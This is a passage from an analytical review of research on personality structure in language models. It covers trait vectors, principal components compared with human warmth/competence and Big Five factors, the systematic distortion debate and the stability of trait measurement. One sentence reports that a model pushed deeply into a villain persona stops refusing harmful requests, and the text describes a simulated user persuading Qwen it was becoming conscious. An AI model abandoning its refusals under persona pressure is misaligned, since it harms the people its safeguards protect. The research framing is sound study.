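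The first principal component of Qwen's 385 trait vectors explains 37 per cent of their variance. Scales with large scores on it include knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy, vague–precise, deep–shallow and factual–exaggerating. The second explains 22 per cent, and its scales include warm–cold, friendly–unfriendly, joyful–miserable, cruel–kind and forgiving–vengeful. Geng and colleagues interpret the two components as intellectual competence and social warmth, the two dimensions of Rosenberg's map.

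They don't state whether they centred the vectors first, but their average vector is so short that centring makes little difference. Subtracting that vector changed the Mantel correlation only from 0.7647 to 0.7645.

Competence comes before warmth among the components, while Fiske and colleagues give warmth priority. But the components are ordered by how much the listed traits vary along them, and this variation doesn't show which quality people notice first or care about more.

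Human ratings from the same quiz produce a similar order of dimensions. *Ousiometrics* (2021), a paper about the dimensions of meaning, describes a singular value decomposition of ratings of 2,000 characters. The first dimension runs from incompetent, stupid and weak to capable, intelligent and powerful. The second runs from virtuous, pure and humble to corrupt, depraved and arrogant. So the order is not evidence that Qwen organises character differently from the quiz's raters.

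The dimensions also differ somewhat in content. The human competence dimension includes power and purpose, whereas Qwen's includes precision and a large vocabulary. This difference may come from how Geng and colleagues recorded the traits, since a written reply shows vocabulary more easily than power. On the second dimension, people seem to separate good characters from wicked ones, while Qwen's list is more about being cheerful and friendly. Fiske and colleagues count both as warmth, but sociability and morality were separate factors in the free descriptions that Connor and colleagues collected, so calling both warmth may obscure a difference.

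The variance in human ratings is also spread over more dimensions. Prama and colleagues report that their first three dimensions explain 24.4, 20.4 and 14.6 per cent of the variance, which together is about the 59 per cent that Qwen's first two explain. *Archetypometrics of 'Friends'* (2026) reports that six dimensions explain 74.6 per cent. The third human dimension runs from serious, predictable and humourless to playful, unpredictable and funny. It resembles the "regulated to reactive" component that Lu and colleagues found first in Gemma and Qwen 3. Qwen 2.5's third component explains less than 10 per cent of the variance, and Geng and colleagues don't name it.

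#### Testing the match directly

The claim that Qwen's components match Rosenberg's axes is based on interpreting the traits with large scores. Rosenberg's team used ratings of two qualities, chosen beforehand, to fit the axes to a map whose orientation was arbitrary, so the axes are not principal components.

Researchers could repeat the 1968 procedure on Qwen's vectors. People would rate both ends of each scale for social and for intellectual desirability. A regression would then find the direction in the plane of the first two components that best predicts each set of ratings. If the two directions lay close to the components and predicted the ratings well, the evidence for a match would be much stronger. If they lay at 45 degrees to the components, Qwen would have the same plane as people but different main axes within it.

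Geng and colleagues could run a simpler check with data they already have. They could apply PCA to the human ratings of the 385 traits and correlate the traits' scores on the human components with their scores on Qwen's. This would compare Qwen with human ratings of the same traits instead of with a 1968 study of 64 words, but they don't appear to report it.

It is not known whether Qwen uses either component when it writes. Geng and colleagues did not steer the model with them, and they acknowledge that two tables can share a structure that the model's behaviour does not depend on.

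### Reading characters from their dialogue

The trait vectors came from replies that Qwen wrote while acting. To test whether the vectors work on other text, Geng and colleagues collected Wikiquote quotations for 256 characters who had not appeared in the prompts. Each character had at least 300 words of dialogue, which contained hardly any explicit trait words.

The researchers ran a character's lines through Qwen, averaged the activations at layer 20, and scored the character on each of 385 traits by correlating the average with that trait's vector. They then compared these scores with human ratings of the character. The median correlation between scores and ratings across the characters was 0.328. It rose to 0.403 on the 195 traits for which Qwen's table agreed best with the human one, and 93 per cent of the characters had a positive correlation on those traits. For Michael Corleone of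 *The Godfather*, it was 0.77.

The correlation was negative for 18 characters. Little John's blunt lines in *Robin Hood* gave him a cold, self-interested profile, though people see him as a warm companion. Aladdin scored as studious and disciplined. Denny Crane, an absent-minded lawyer in *Boston Legal*, scored as focused and precise. Geng and colleagues conclude that the method picks up how a character talks, which often differs in fiction from who the character is. Crane speaks confidently, and only the plot shows his decline.

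These failures are evidence against the possibility that Qwen recognised characters from famous lines and drew on what people think of them. Its training data probably includes online discussion of many of these films, but recognition should have helped with Little John and Aladdin, who are both well known.

The failures also suggest a less interesting explanation for the successes. An activation contains a large part that is common to any passage of dialogue, along with a part that is particular to the character. If $c$ is the common part, $d_P$ the particular part for passage $P$, and $h_T$ the vector for trait $T$, then apart from rescaling, the character's score on the trait is

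$$(c + d_P)\cdot h_T = c\cdot h_T + d_P\cdot h_T$$

The first term adds the same profile to every character's result, for all 256 results, and no described step removes it. Human ratings also have a shared profile, because fictional characters have much in common. If the fixed profile resembles the average character, most of the correlations will be positive even if Qwen extracts no information from the individual lines.

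In all three published failures, the profile was colder or more disciplined than the character. A bias in that direction in the fixed profile would explain this, and would also make the result for Michael Corleone, who is both cold and disciplined, look better than it should. Three examples are too few to establish such a bias, and the explanation about speech also fits them.

The significance test doesn't distinguish the two explanations. Geng and colleagues shuffled the trait names, in the same way for every character, and no shuffle produced a median as high as the real one. But shuffling the traits destroys any match with the average character as well as any match with the individual. A better test is to shuffle the characters, comparing Aladdin's lines with the ratings of Little John, Denny Crane and the rest. If a character's dialogue matched his own ratings much better than it matched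 other people's, the trait vectors would be detecting something specific to him.

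## Comparison with the Big Five

Psychologists derived the Big Five from dictionary words that describe people. They relied on the lexical hypothesis, which holds that people coin words for the differences between one another that matter, so a language's vocabulary should cover most of personality. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert counted 17,953 such words in English. Nobody can rate that many, so later researchers chose a shorter list, collected ratings on it and reduced the ratings to a few dimensions, as *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022) describes.

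### Ratings and rotation

One of the standard data sets comes from a 1996 paper by Gerard Saucier and Lewis Goldberg. It contains 899 sets of ratings on 435 familiar adjectives. People described themselves in 507 of the sets and described someone else in the other 392.

The first five principal components of these ratings explain only 22.4 per cent of the variance, while four to seven components explain 70 per cent of the variance in Lu and colleagues' trait vectors. Each trait vector is an average over many answers, which removes most of the noise, whereas each human rating is one person's opinion on one occasion. The higher percentage therefore doesn't mean that personality is simpler in a language model.

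The five components are not yet the Big Five, because Saucier and Goldberg also rotated them with varimax. Varimax works on loadings, which are the correlations between each adjective and each component. As *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) explains, it turns the axes to maximise the variance of the squared loadings within each factor, summed over the factors:

$$V = \sum_k \operatorname{Var}_i\left(b_{ik}^2\right)$$

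Here $b_{ik}$ is the loading of adjective $i$ on factor $k$. Suppose "kind" has a loading of 0.7 on both of two factors, while "tidy" has 0.7 on the first and −0.7 on the second. All the squared loadings are 0.49, so $V$ is zero. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives "kind" loadings of 0.99 and 0, and "tidy" loadings of 0 and 0.99. Each factor now has squared loadings of 0.98 and 0, so $V$ rises to 0.48.

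Before rotation, the first component combines kindness and tidiness into something close to a scale from good to bad, and the second contrasts the two. After rotation, kindness and tidiness each have their own factor.

Rotation has a large effect on the real data too. When Cutler and Condon reanalysed the 1996 ratings, only extraversion stayed nearly the same after varimax rotation of the five components.

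### Factors above the five

Varimax keeps the five factors perpendicular, but people's scores on Big Five questionnaires usually correlate. In *Who excels in online learning in Japan?*, the largest correlation is 0.29, between agreeableness and conscientiousness. Neuroticism correlates negatively with three of the other traits and has no correlation with openness. Reversing neuroticism to measure emotional stability makes all ten correlations zero or positive.

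Small correlations like these are enough to produce a general component, which some psychologists call the general factor of personality. In a PCA of the Japanese table, all five traits load in the same direction on the first component, which explains about 34 per cent of the variance. If the traits were uncorrelated, each component would explain 20 per cent. In *The Relationship Between Trait Emotional Intelligence and Personality*, which used a different questionnaire, the first component explains 38 per cent.

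In *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five*, Digman (1997) applied factor analysis to the correlations among the five traits from 14 studies, five of them on children and adolescents. He found two broader factors. Alpha combined agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and he interpreted it as socialisation. Beta combined extraversion and intellect, and he interpreted it as personal growth. Later researchers often call these factors stability and plasticity, respectively.

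The evidence for these two factors is disputed. *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five Model of Personality* reanalysed the same 14 tables and found that Digman's model fitted badly, gave improper solutions (such as a negative variance) or did both in almost all of them. The Japanese correlations show the pattern only weakly. The three alpha traits correlate at 0.23 on average, but openness correlates slightly more with agreeableness than with extraversion, its partner in beta.

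Some of the correlation between the five traits comes from bias in the raters. Someone who likes a colleague may rate her as kind, reliable and clever without much evidence, which psychologists call the halo effect. According to *when personality psychologists are high* (2019), a post on a researcher's blog, a 2006 study by Colin DeYoung compared different methods of measurement and found strong evidence for a general evaluative bias. But some correlations remained across methods, consistent with higher-order factors.

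Questionnaire wording is another possible cause. *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor Due to Item Phrasing* argues that trait theories confuse how often people do something with how well they do it. It also notes that Goldberg placed a general good-to-bad evaluation at the top of the trait hierarchy.

Studies in languages other than English often fail to reproduce all of the Big Five factors. *Toward a Model of Personality Competencies Underlying Social and Emotional Skills* reports wide acceptance that only two broad factors, self-regulation and dynamism, appear everywhere. A language model with fewer than five clear factors would therefore not necessarily differ from people.

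### The congruence coefficient

Psychologists usually compare factors from two studies with Tucker's congruence coefficient. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the loadings of trait $i$ on the two factors, it is

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2 \, \sum_i y_i^2}}$$

This is the cosine similarity between the two lists of loadings. Here is an invented example:

| Trait | Human factor | Model factor |
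|---|---|---|
| Kind | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Warm | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Tidy | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The products add up to 0.84. The squares add up to 1.00 for the human factor and 0.97 for the model's, so $\phi$ is 0.84/√0.97, or 0.85.

Cutler and Condon follow a convention in which a congruence above 0.95 means that two factors are identical, and one from 0.85 to 0.94 means that they are fairly similar. The example just reaches 0.85, even though the model's factor contains a good deal of tidiness. An equal blend of kindness and tidiness, like the unrotated component described earlier, has a congruence of only 0.71 with pure kindness.

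### Trait words in sentences and stories

Cutler and Condon repeated the lexical method but replaced the raters with DeBERTa, a Microsoft language model that fills in blanks in text. For each of the 435 adjectives, they wrote a sentence that began "Those close to me say I have a", followed by two blanks, then the adjective, then the word "personality". They averaged the model's activations at the two blanks, which gave each adjective a vector of 1,024 numbers. They then correlated the vectors as if each number were one person's rating.

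The model's correlations had the same sign as the human ones for 75 per cent of the pairs of adjectives, and their average size was 0.25, against 0.09 for the human ones. The model's first three unrotated components had congruences of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79 with the first three from human ratings. Cutler and Condon call all three congruent, though only the first reaches 0.85. Combining eight sentences raised the congruences to 0.93, 0.83 and 0.81.

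DeBERTa's first component has amiable, sincere, generous and kind at one end, and Cutler and Condon identify it with agreeableness. "Intelligent" has a loading of 0.77 on this component, almost as high as "kind", so the component at least partly reflects how favorable a trait is in general. The second component runs from impetuous and excitable to sedate and restrained, and the third from exacting and strict to lax and gullible.

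Cutler and Condon tested 18 models, and none produced a separate factor for neuroticism or for intellect. They take this as a reason to doubt that these two belong among the broadest dimensions of personality. The fourth and fifth components were also the least clear in the human data, which supports their doubt. But a method based on single sentences may lose information that human raters have. When they gave a multilingual model the adjectives in English and Spanish together, its first component separated the two languages, so the largest component does not necessarily reflect personality.

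By contrast, Suh, Moon and colleagues found support for five factors in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*. They gave language models 208 personal stories, asked for an adjective describing each author, and recorded the probability of each of Goldberg's 100 standard adjectives for the Big Five. Singular value decomposition of the log probabilities gave five components that explained 74.3 per cent of the variance. The researchers matched them, in order, to extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness.

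This result is much less surprising given that GPT-4 wrote the stories for characters who were high or low on each Big Five trait, in all 32 combinations. The characters therefore differed mainly in these traits. The experiment shows that a model can recover these differences from a story that doesn't name them, but not that they are the main dimensions along which the model would otherwise distinguish people.

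The match is also looser than the claimed one-to-one correspondence. The ten adjectives at one end of the openness component include anxious, introverted, withdrawn and distrustful, and none is an openness word. Creative and imaginative appear at the other end, alongside daring and energetic. The component would be better described as ranging from withdrawn to adventurous.

The loadings published by Suh and colleagues allow a rough calculation of congruences, which they didn't compute themselves. The target for extraversion is a list with 1 for each of its ten positive adjectives, −1 for each of its ten negative ones and 0 for the other 80. Multiplying each entry by that adjective's loading on the first component and summing the results gives 2.75. The loadings form a vector of length 1 and the target has length √20, so the congruence is 2.75/4.47, or 0.62. The same calculation gives 0.63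 for agreeableness, 0.56 for conscientiousness, 0.48 for neuroticism and 0.23 for openness. Human loadings would make a better target than 1s, −1s and 0s, and rotation might improve the match, but these figures are all well below 0.85.

### Traits trained into the weights

*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026) trains traits into a model instead of prompting for them. It is a draft on the project's website, and some experiments are still running, so its numbers may change.

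The model is Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model from Alibaba. The experiment uses 134 traits: Goldberg's 100 adjectives, with 20 for each of the Big Five, and 34 others from a larger lexicon. For each trait, another language model described a character and then wrote pairs of replies to the same prompts, one in character and one as the opposite character. Training Qwen to prefer the in-character replies produced an adapter, a compact set of changes to the model's weights (the numbers a network learns in training).

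The researchers treated the changes in each adapter as one long vector, so they could compare adapters the same way they compared trait vectors. They applied factor analysis with an oblique rotation and kept five factors. The table compares each factor with the Big Five dimension it most resembles.

| Adapter factor | Closest human factor | Congruence |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Agreeableness | 0.66 |
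| Competence | Conscientiousness | 0.57 |
| Fearful withdrawal | Emotional stability | 0.41 |
| Arousal | Extraversion | 0.54 |
| Imagination | Intellect | 0.68 |

The draft acknowledges that none of the congruences reaches 0.85. It suggests that the third and fourth factors are rotated relative to the human factors, since fearful withdrawal also has a congruence of 0.34 with extraversion, and arousal has a congruence of −0.35 with emotional stability. But rotation can explain only part of the shortfall. If the loadings on the two factors are roughly perpendicular, the best rotation would raise the congruence for emotional stability to about 0.54 (the square root of 0.41² + 0.35²) and for extraversion to about 0.64.

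Two control experiments support the weaker claim that the adapters have some Big Five structure. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected replies in half of each trait's pairs, factor analysis found no factors. When they left the pairs intact but assigned them to the wrong trait names, the analysis found eight strong factors that matched the Big Five labels no better than chance. Coherent training data can therefore easily produce strong factors, so only their agreement with the labels is evidence of Big Five structure.

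The factors also differ in how precisely they control behaviour. The *Behaviour* page of the Personality in weight space website reports scores from a judge model that wasn't shown which change the researchers had made. Adding the warmth direction to the weights moved agreeableness about ten times as much as the other four traits on average. Fearful withdrawal, the factor that matched the Big Five least well, was also the least specific, and adding it moved all five traits by similar amounts.

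#### Warm and unsystematic

Before rotation, the adapters' first principal component explains about 13 per cent of the variance and combines agreeableness with low conscientiousness. According to *PC1*, another page on the website, the component has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the agreeableness direction and −0.70 with the conscientiousness direction. Unsystematic, pleasant, sympathetic and agreeable are at one end, and unsympathetic, cold, unemotional and assertive are at the other.

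The two cosines also imply that the agreeableness and conscientiousness directions partly oppose each other. The component lies 34.7 degrees from the agreeableness direction and 45.6 degrees from the reverse of the conscientiousness direction, so agreeableness and reversed conscientiousness are at most 80.3 degrees apart. The cosine between agreeableness and conscientiousness is therefore −0.17 or lower. In people, the two traits usually correlate positively.

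### Factors from conversations and from many models

All of these studies start with human trait words, so they can't find a dimension that has no word for it. *Persona Cartography* (2026) tried to avoid this with the unsupervised search described earlier, which derived the factors tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution from simulated 15-turn conversations. The simulated users came from 25 character types and 100 scripts.

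The design resembles a human personality study, but with conversations instead of people. People's personalities persist across situations, whereas these conversations were all between one model and different users, so a factor such as initiative may partly reflect how much each user invited it. The factors only partly replicated in other models.

They then trained one adapter to raise initiative, the largest factor, and another to lower it. The adapter for raising initiative worked, while the one for lowering it had a weaker and less specific effect. Both also reduced epistemic caution. This is some evidence that initiative is a disposition that training can change, although initiative is not independent of the other factors.

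*Persona Cartography* also covers adapters trained for the high and low ends of each Big Five trait in six models, and reports that their effects roughly add up when combined. Effects added up less closely in the study of 134 adapters, where ten mixtures of its Big Five directions typically deviated from simple addition by 53 per cent of the predicted effect.

A closer parallel to the human studies would treat each language model as an individual. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) does this with 50 models and 45 questionnaires, using one summary score per questionnaire so that long questionnaires don't dominate the components. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applies factor analysis to 240 questions, but has only 25 models. Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors, many of them small effects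 of method, so the researchers compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose among them using both measures of fit and their own judgement. The models are also less independent of each other than the people in a human sample, since several come from the same developer.

The dimensions that distinguish models from each other may differ from those that distinguish the characters a single model can play. For example, if every model were equally kind by default, kindness would not distinguish the models, even though each could still play both a saint and a bully.

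### Why the first components disagree

Lu and colleagues' first trait component looks more like Digman's alpha. "Conscientious" is at the same end as "diplomatic" and "supportive" in Llama, and as "calm" in Gemma and Qwen. In no single model do the five words nearest that end clearly cover all three alpha traits, so the resemblance depends on reading the three lists together. Bhandari and colleagues' trait directions similarly resemble beta, since their largest overlap was between extraversion and openness.

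The adapters differ from this pattern only in agreeableness. Their first component has a cosine of −0.33 with emotional stability, which puts stability on the same side as conscientiousness, as in alpha. When steered along this component, Qwen also writes text that resembles Lu and colleagues' "regulated to reactive" axis. The website describes giddy, exclamatory answers at one end and terse, professional ones at the other. Warmth is on the giddy side in the adapters but on the regulated side in Llama's activations.

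A modest change in how two traits relate can cause a switch like this. If two equally variable traits have a correlation of $r$, their principal components are the two blends from the kind-and-tidy example, with variances of

$$1 + r \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - r$$

for "both or neither" and "one without the other". With $r$ at 0.29, as for agreeableness and conscientiousness in the Japanese study, the first blend explains 64.5 per cent of the variance. With $r$ at −0.17, the second blend comes first, with 58.5 per cent. The traits and the plane they span are the same in both cases. Real data sets contain many more traits, but first components can still look like opposites when the underlying correlations differ by less than half a point.

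Rotation removes this effect, and the adapters' warmth and competence become separate factors, as agreeableness and conscientiousness are in people. Llama's agreeable-to-antagonistic component might split in the same way if rotated.

The adapter study has evidence against attributing the discrepancy to the difference between weights and activations. Its researchers also gave the unmodified Qwen each character description as a prompt and recorded its activations. The similarities among the resulting 134 vectors correlated at 0.70 with those among the adapters, and each of the five adapter factors matched one in the activations, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.92. This agreement would be hard to explain if weights and activations were organised very differently. However, the adapters and activation vectors were based on the same descriptions, so any peculiarity in how the descriptions portray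 a trait would appear in both.

The descriptions are a more likely cause, because the model that wrote them may have made unsystematic characters charming and systematic ones cold. The length of a reply could have a similar effect, because it is hard to be effusive in a terse, orderly answer. People can more easily show both traits, since they can be affectionate at dinner and well organised at work the next morning.

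Human raters may also create some of the positive correlation through the halo effect, by rating acquaintances they like more favorably across traits. This bias doesn't directly affect the training of an adapter. It could do so indirectly, through the text the models learned from, but that text also contains opposing stereotypes, such as the kind-hearted slob and the cold professional.

The studies also used different trait lists, which can change the order of the components. This is probably part of why Geng and colleagues found separate components for competence and warmth in another Qwen model. But the choice of list can't explain the negative cosine between agreeableness and conscientiousness, which depends only on the words for those two traits.

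The cosine between the agreeableness and conscientiousness vectors would therefore make a better test than the first component. Researchers could compute these vectors from Goldberg's 40 adjectives for the two traits in both Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-4B, using Lu and colleagues' style of instructions in one run and the adapter study's character descriptions in another. If the cosine's sign changed with the prompts in both models, the wording would explain the difference. If the sign differed between the models under both sets of prompts, Llama and Qwen would differ in how they relate agreeableness to conscientiousness.

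## Whether a learned axis is the same construct as a human trait

Agreeableness is a construct, an attribute that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists infer it from a pattern of ratings, test answers and behaviour. The argument that an axis in a language model represents the same construct goes roughly like this:

1. Traits go together in the model much as they go together in people.
2. Which traits go together depends on what the traits are.
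3. An axis that occupies the same place among the model's traits as agreeableness does among human traits therefore represents agreeableness.

There is fairly good evidence that traits are related in similar ways in humans and models. Geng and colleagues found that the human and model tables of trait relations agreed closely, although none of the adapter factors in the previous section closely matched a Big Five factor.

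Some correlations between human traits also appear in language models' questionnaire answers. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave a Big Five questionnaire and a self-regulation questionnaire to six pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions. In the tuned versions, self-regulation scores rose with conscientiousness, agreeableness, openness and extraversion and fell with neuroticism, mostly as they do in people. In the pretrained versions, only conscientiousness and agreeableness were reliably linked to self-regulation.

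Inferring the same trait from a similar structure is much harder to defend. A casting director knows that forgiving characters are usually warm and vengeful ones usually cold. Her beliefs have the same structure as the characters' behaviour, but she may be neither forgiving nor warm herself. A model that has learned which traits go together resembles the rater in a human rating study, rather than the person being rated.

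### Differences between people and differences between performances

The Big Five summarise differences between people, and Lu and colleagues' components summarise differences between one network's performances. To see how far apart these can be, suppose a judge scores how warm each of several models sounds when it plays each of several personas. We can split the score for model $m$ and persona $p$ into parts:

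$$x_{mp} = \mu + a_m + b_p + c_{mp}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is what model $m$ adds to every performance, $b_p$ is what persona $p$ adds in any model, and $c_{mp}$ is the effect specific to that pairing. Personality psychologists are mainly interested in the $a$ terms, with people in place of models.

A trait vector is the difference between two sets of performances by the same model, so $a_m$, the part that would correspond to the model's own disposition, cancels. Researchers can still locate the default Assistant on an axis, as Lu and colleagues did, but differences between models play no part in finding that axis.

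Two traits can rise and fall together within each model but vary in opposite directions between models. Suppose the judge scores two models for warmth and tidiness. By default, model A gets 60 for warmth and 80 for tidiness, and model B gets 80 and 60. In both models, a villain prompt lowers both scores by 40, and a saint prompt raises both by 20. Warmth and tidiness then have a correlation of 1 within each model, even though the warmer model is the less tidy one. PCA on either model's performances would return an axis from "warm and tidy" to "cold and untidy", which would not describe how A and B differ.

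The same thing happens with people. Those who exercise a lot tend to have a slow resting pulse, but anyone's pulse quickens during exercise. The studies described earlier that treat 25 or 50 models as individuals have the variation between individuals needed for a comparison with human factors, but they use questionnaire answers rather than activations.

### Whether the structure is in people or in words

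Psychologists have argued for decades about whether trait structure describes people. In the 1970s, the anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade proposed the systematic distortion hypothesis, which holds that people rating others from memory fill in gaps with their sense of which words have similar meanings. A rater who remembers someone as friendly would also rate him as generous because the words seem similar, whether or not he had acted generously.

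*Personality Traits* (Romer and Revelle, 1984) summarises, then criticises, the evidence from seven studies reviewed by Shweder and D'Andrade. In these studies, observers recorded people's behaviour as it happened and later rated the same people from memory. Observers also judged how similar the behaviour categories were in meaning. Each study therefore gave three tables of how the categories were related, based on the recorded behaviour, the ratings and the judgements of meaning. The ratings and meaning tables had an average correlation of 0.75, while the behaviour table correlated at only 0.26 with the meaning table and about 0.25 with the ratings table.

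A partial correlation shows how little of the behaviour is left in the ratings once meaning is taken out. If $R$ stands for ratings, $B$ for behaviour and $S$ for similarity of meaning, then

$$r_{RB \cdot S} = \frac{r_{RB} - r_{RS}\,r_{BS}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{RS}^2)(1 - r_{BS}^2)}}$$

With the averages above, this comes to about 0.09. With behaviour held constant, the link between ratings and meaning is still 0.73. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over seven studies, but the gap between the two figures is large.

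Shweder and D'Andrade accepted that people may have stable patterns of behaviour, but denied that these patterns are organised into the traits that raters report.

#### The reply about coding

Jack Block and two colleagues objected in 1979 that the match between tables depends on how researchers define the behaviours, and that counting acts is a poor way to measure a complex psychological concept. Shweder and D'Andrade answered that they were not designing a personality test, and that they needed a simple, direct record of behaviour to tell whether people's memories of that behaviour were distorted.

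Romer and Revelle argue that the simple record was the problem. Observers usually ticked the one category that best fitted each act and gave all the others a zero. For example, eight categories can be arranged in a circle in the order dominant, arrogant, cold, introverted, submissive, unassuming, warm and extraverted. Neighbours overlap in meaning, and on the standard model of these terms they correlate at 0.71. But if observers tick one category per act, and each category is ticked for one act in eight, every pair correlates at −1/7, or about −0.14. A sociable act that is also rather dominant counts as zero for dominance, so "dominant" appears no more related to "extraverted" than to "warm".

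Romer and Revelle suggest scoring each act on all eight categories, from 2 for the best fit down to −2 for the opposite. In the same example, neighbouring categories then correlate at 0.67, close to the correct value. When their own observers scored acts this way, the immediate records fully explained the link between meaning and memory, but the results again supported systematic distortion when observers only ticked a category.

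This is a good answer to the objection that the structure is an artifact of memory. It is a weaker answer to the broader worry about words, since an observer may score a dominant act as somewhat extraverted only because the two words overlap in meaning. Romer and Revelle accept that meaning affects how people describe an act, and think this is unavoidable in any description of behaviour. Ideally, they would give each category its own observer, so that no one person's sense of the words could connect the records, but they concede that this is perhaps utopian.

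#### What this means for a model trained on text

If Shweder and D'Andrade were right, a table of human trait ratings largely reflects what the trait words mean. Language models learn word meanings from text, so Qwen's match with the human table would be unsurprising. Both would reflect the same assumptions about which traits go together, and the match would not be evidence about how anyone behaves.

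If Romer and Revelle were right, the ratings reflect real behaviour as observers described it at the time. Diaries, biographies and novels contain many such descriptions, so a model could learn the structure from those. Both sides of the debate therefore predict a match, and a high correlation wouldn't show which side is right.

Geng and colleagues' view that trait structure is "latent in language" is compatible with either answer. Their control for near-synonyms helps a little, but words such as "generous" and "friendly" can be related in meaning without being synonyms.

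A better test would add a third table, in which people rate how similar the 385 scales are in meaning, without thinking of any characters. The researchers would then compute the partial correlation between the human ratings and Qwen's vectors, holding meaning constant. The most useful pairs would be those where similarity in meaning doesn't match how people behave. For example, punctual people might turn out to be tidy, even though the two words have different meanings. If Qwen's vectors reproduced many such pairs, they would contain information about people beyond the meanings of words. Like the casting director's knowledge, this would still be information about people, and wouldn't show that the model has the traits itself.

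### Whose trait it would be

One approach in *Semantic and Linguistic Aspects of Personality* treats personality as a set of statements about a subject. "Petty" is not yet a statement, because it leaves open who is petty. For a language model's axis, there are at least three possibilities:

- The axis may describe what the model knows about a trait concept, such as how petty people talk.
- It may describe the character that the model is currently playing.
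- It may describe a stable disposition of the system, which would persist across conversations and tasks.

*Where is the Mind?* contains two small experiments that help separate these. Both use the conversation in which Lu and colleagues' simulated user persuaded Qwen 3 32B that it was becoming conscious. In one experiment, the researchers held Qwen's activations near the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis while it wrote its replies, but not while it processed the user's messages. Activations on the user's messages followed almost the same path with and without the intervention.

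The researchers suggest that the network uses the axis to model the user during the user's turns. The activations might instead reflect the style of the user's messages, which were rather mystical. Either way, a position on the axis can describe someone other than the Assistant, which supports the idea that the axis encodes knowledge about speakers in general.

The other experiment also supports a role for the axis in the current character. A transformer stores some of the values it computes for earlier tokens and reuses them when it generates new ones. The researchers shifted these stored values towards the Assistant end by about 15 per cent, only at tokens that Qwen had generated. When asked "who are you?", Qwen called itself a ghost in the machine ten times out of ten before the edit and a language model every time after it. On 12 other questions, a judge's average score for the "awakened"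 persona fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. These results are preliminary and come from one conversation, but the text was the same in both conditions, so the change must come from the stored values.

#### Conversations, personas and models

A stable disposition needs a subject that lasts. *Where is the Mind?* identifies three serious candidates for an individual mind in a language model, if anything counts as one. The first is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation. The second is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. The third is the set of mechanisms in the model that produce a given persona in any conversation where it appears.

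These candidates imply different things about a trait. If the subject is a conversation, Qwen's "personality" changed from sober to mystical within the hour. If the subject is a persona within one conversation, two short-lived individuals appeared in succession, each with its own traits. Only the mechanisms behind a recurring persona last long enough to resemble a person whom psychologists could test twice, months apart.

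The paper acknowledges that this last view depends on an unproven hypothesis, that personas occupy distinct regions of activation space with natural boundaries. It also discusses the objection that a persona is more like a personality than a mind, using the example of Phineas Gage, a railway worker who remained one person even though his character changed after an iron rod went through his brain. This objection may help anyone trying to measure personality, because it treats personas as something like personalities.

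The paper also separates personas from roles, which are shallow profiles on top of a persona. The helpful Assistant still refuses harmful requests while playing Voldemort, but a model pushed deeply into the character does not. Lu and colleagues elicited their 240 traits with short instructions, which probably produced roles. If so, their trait axes may describe how the Assistant plays petty or diplomatic characters, rather than how one persona differs from another.

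### Three requirements for a trait

Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. A structure that resembles that of human personality is only part of the evidence for it. A measure of a personality trait should also give similar results across contexts, predict relevant behaviour, and distinguish the trait from other traits.

#### Stability across contexts

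Questionnaires give unstable results. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* compares two standard Big Five questionnaires with two other methods, using ten versions of the prompts for each. One has a judge score the model's open-ended answers, and the other is the paper's own method, persona-vector neutrality interpolation (PVNI). The table gives the mean and standard deviation for Qwen 2.5 7B across the varied questions.

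| Trait | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Judged free answers | PVNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 82.5 ± 6.4 | 87.5 ± 3.7 | 82.5 ± 1.1 | 83.6 ± 0.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 60.0 ± 7.2 | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 90.5 ± 2.5 | 87.6 ± 0.7 |
| Extraversion | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 75.0 ± 5.9 | 88.5 ± 4.2 | 93.3 ± 0.7 | 93.4 ± 0.7 |
| Neuroticism | 45.0 ± 18.1 | 38.5 ± 9.0 | 28.8 ± 2.9 | 36.5 ± 0.8 |

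On the shorter questionnaire, rewording the questions without changing their meaning could move the neuroticism score by 18 points or more. If people's scores shifted that much with wording, the questionnaire would be useless for measuring their traits.

PVNI works by placing the model's ordinary behaviour between two extremes. The researchers prompt the model to show a trait and to avoid it, have a judge score both sets of answers, and record the activations. They also record activations under a neutral prompt. The score is

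$$\hat s = s_- + \frac{v_n \cdot v_p}{v_p \cdot v_p}\,(s_+ - s_-)$$

Here $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the judge's average scores for showing and avoiding the trait, $v_p$ is the trait vector, and $v_n$ runs from the average "avoid" activation to the neutral one. The fraction measures how far along the trait vector the neutral activation lies. If $s_-$ were 10, $s_+$ were 90 and the neutral activation lay 60 per cent of the way along, the score would be 10 + 0.6 × 80, or 58.

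PVNI has the smallest standard deviation for every trait, though for agreeableness the difference from judged answers is negligible. The methods were also not tested in quite the same way, because the researchers reworded the same questions for the questionnaires but used different questions about the same trait for the other two methods.

A stable measurement can still be inaccurate. PVNI's scores are stable partly by design, since it averages over many answers and confines the result to the range between the two extremes. The four methods' scores differ by far more than PVNI's standard deviations. For Qwen's extraversion, they are 47.5, 66.7, 58.8 and 42.9, and the experiment doesn't show which is right.

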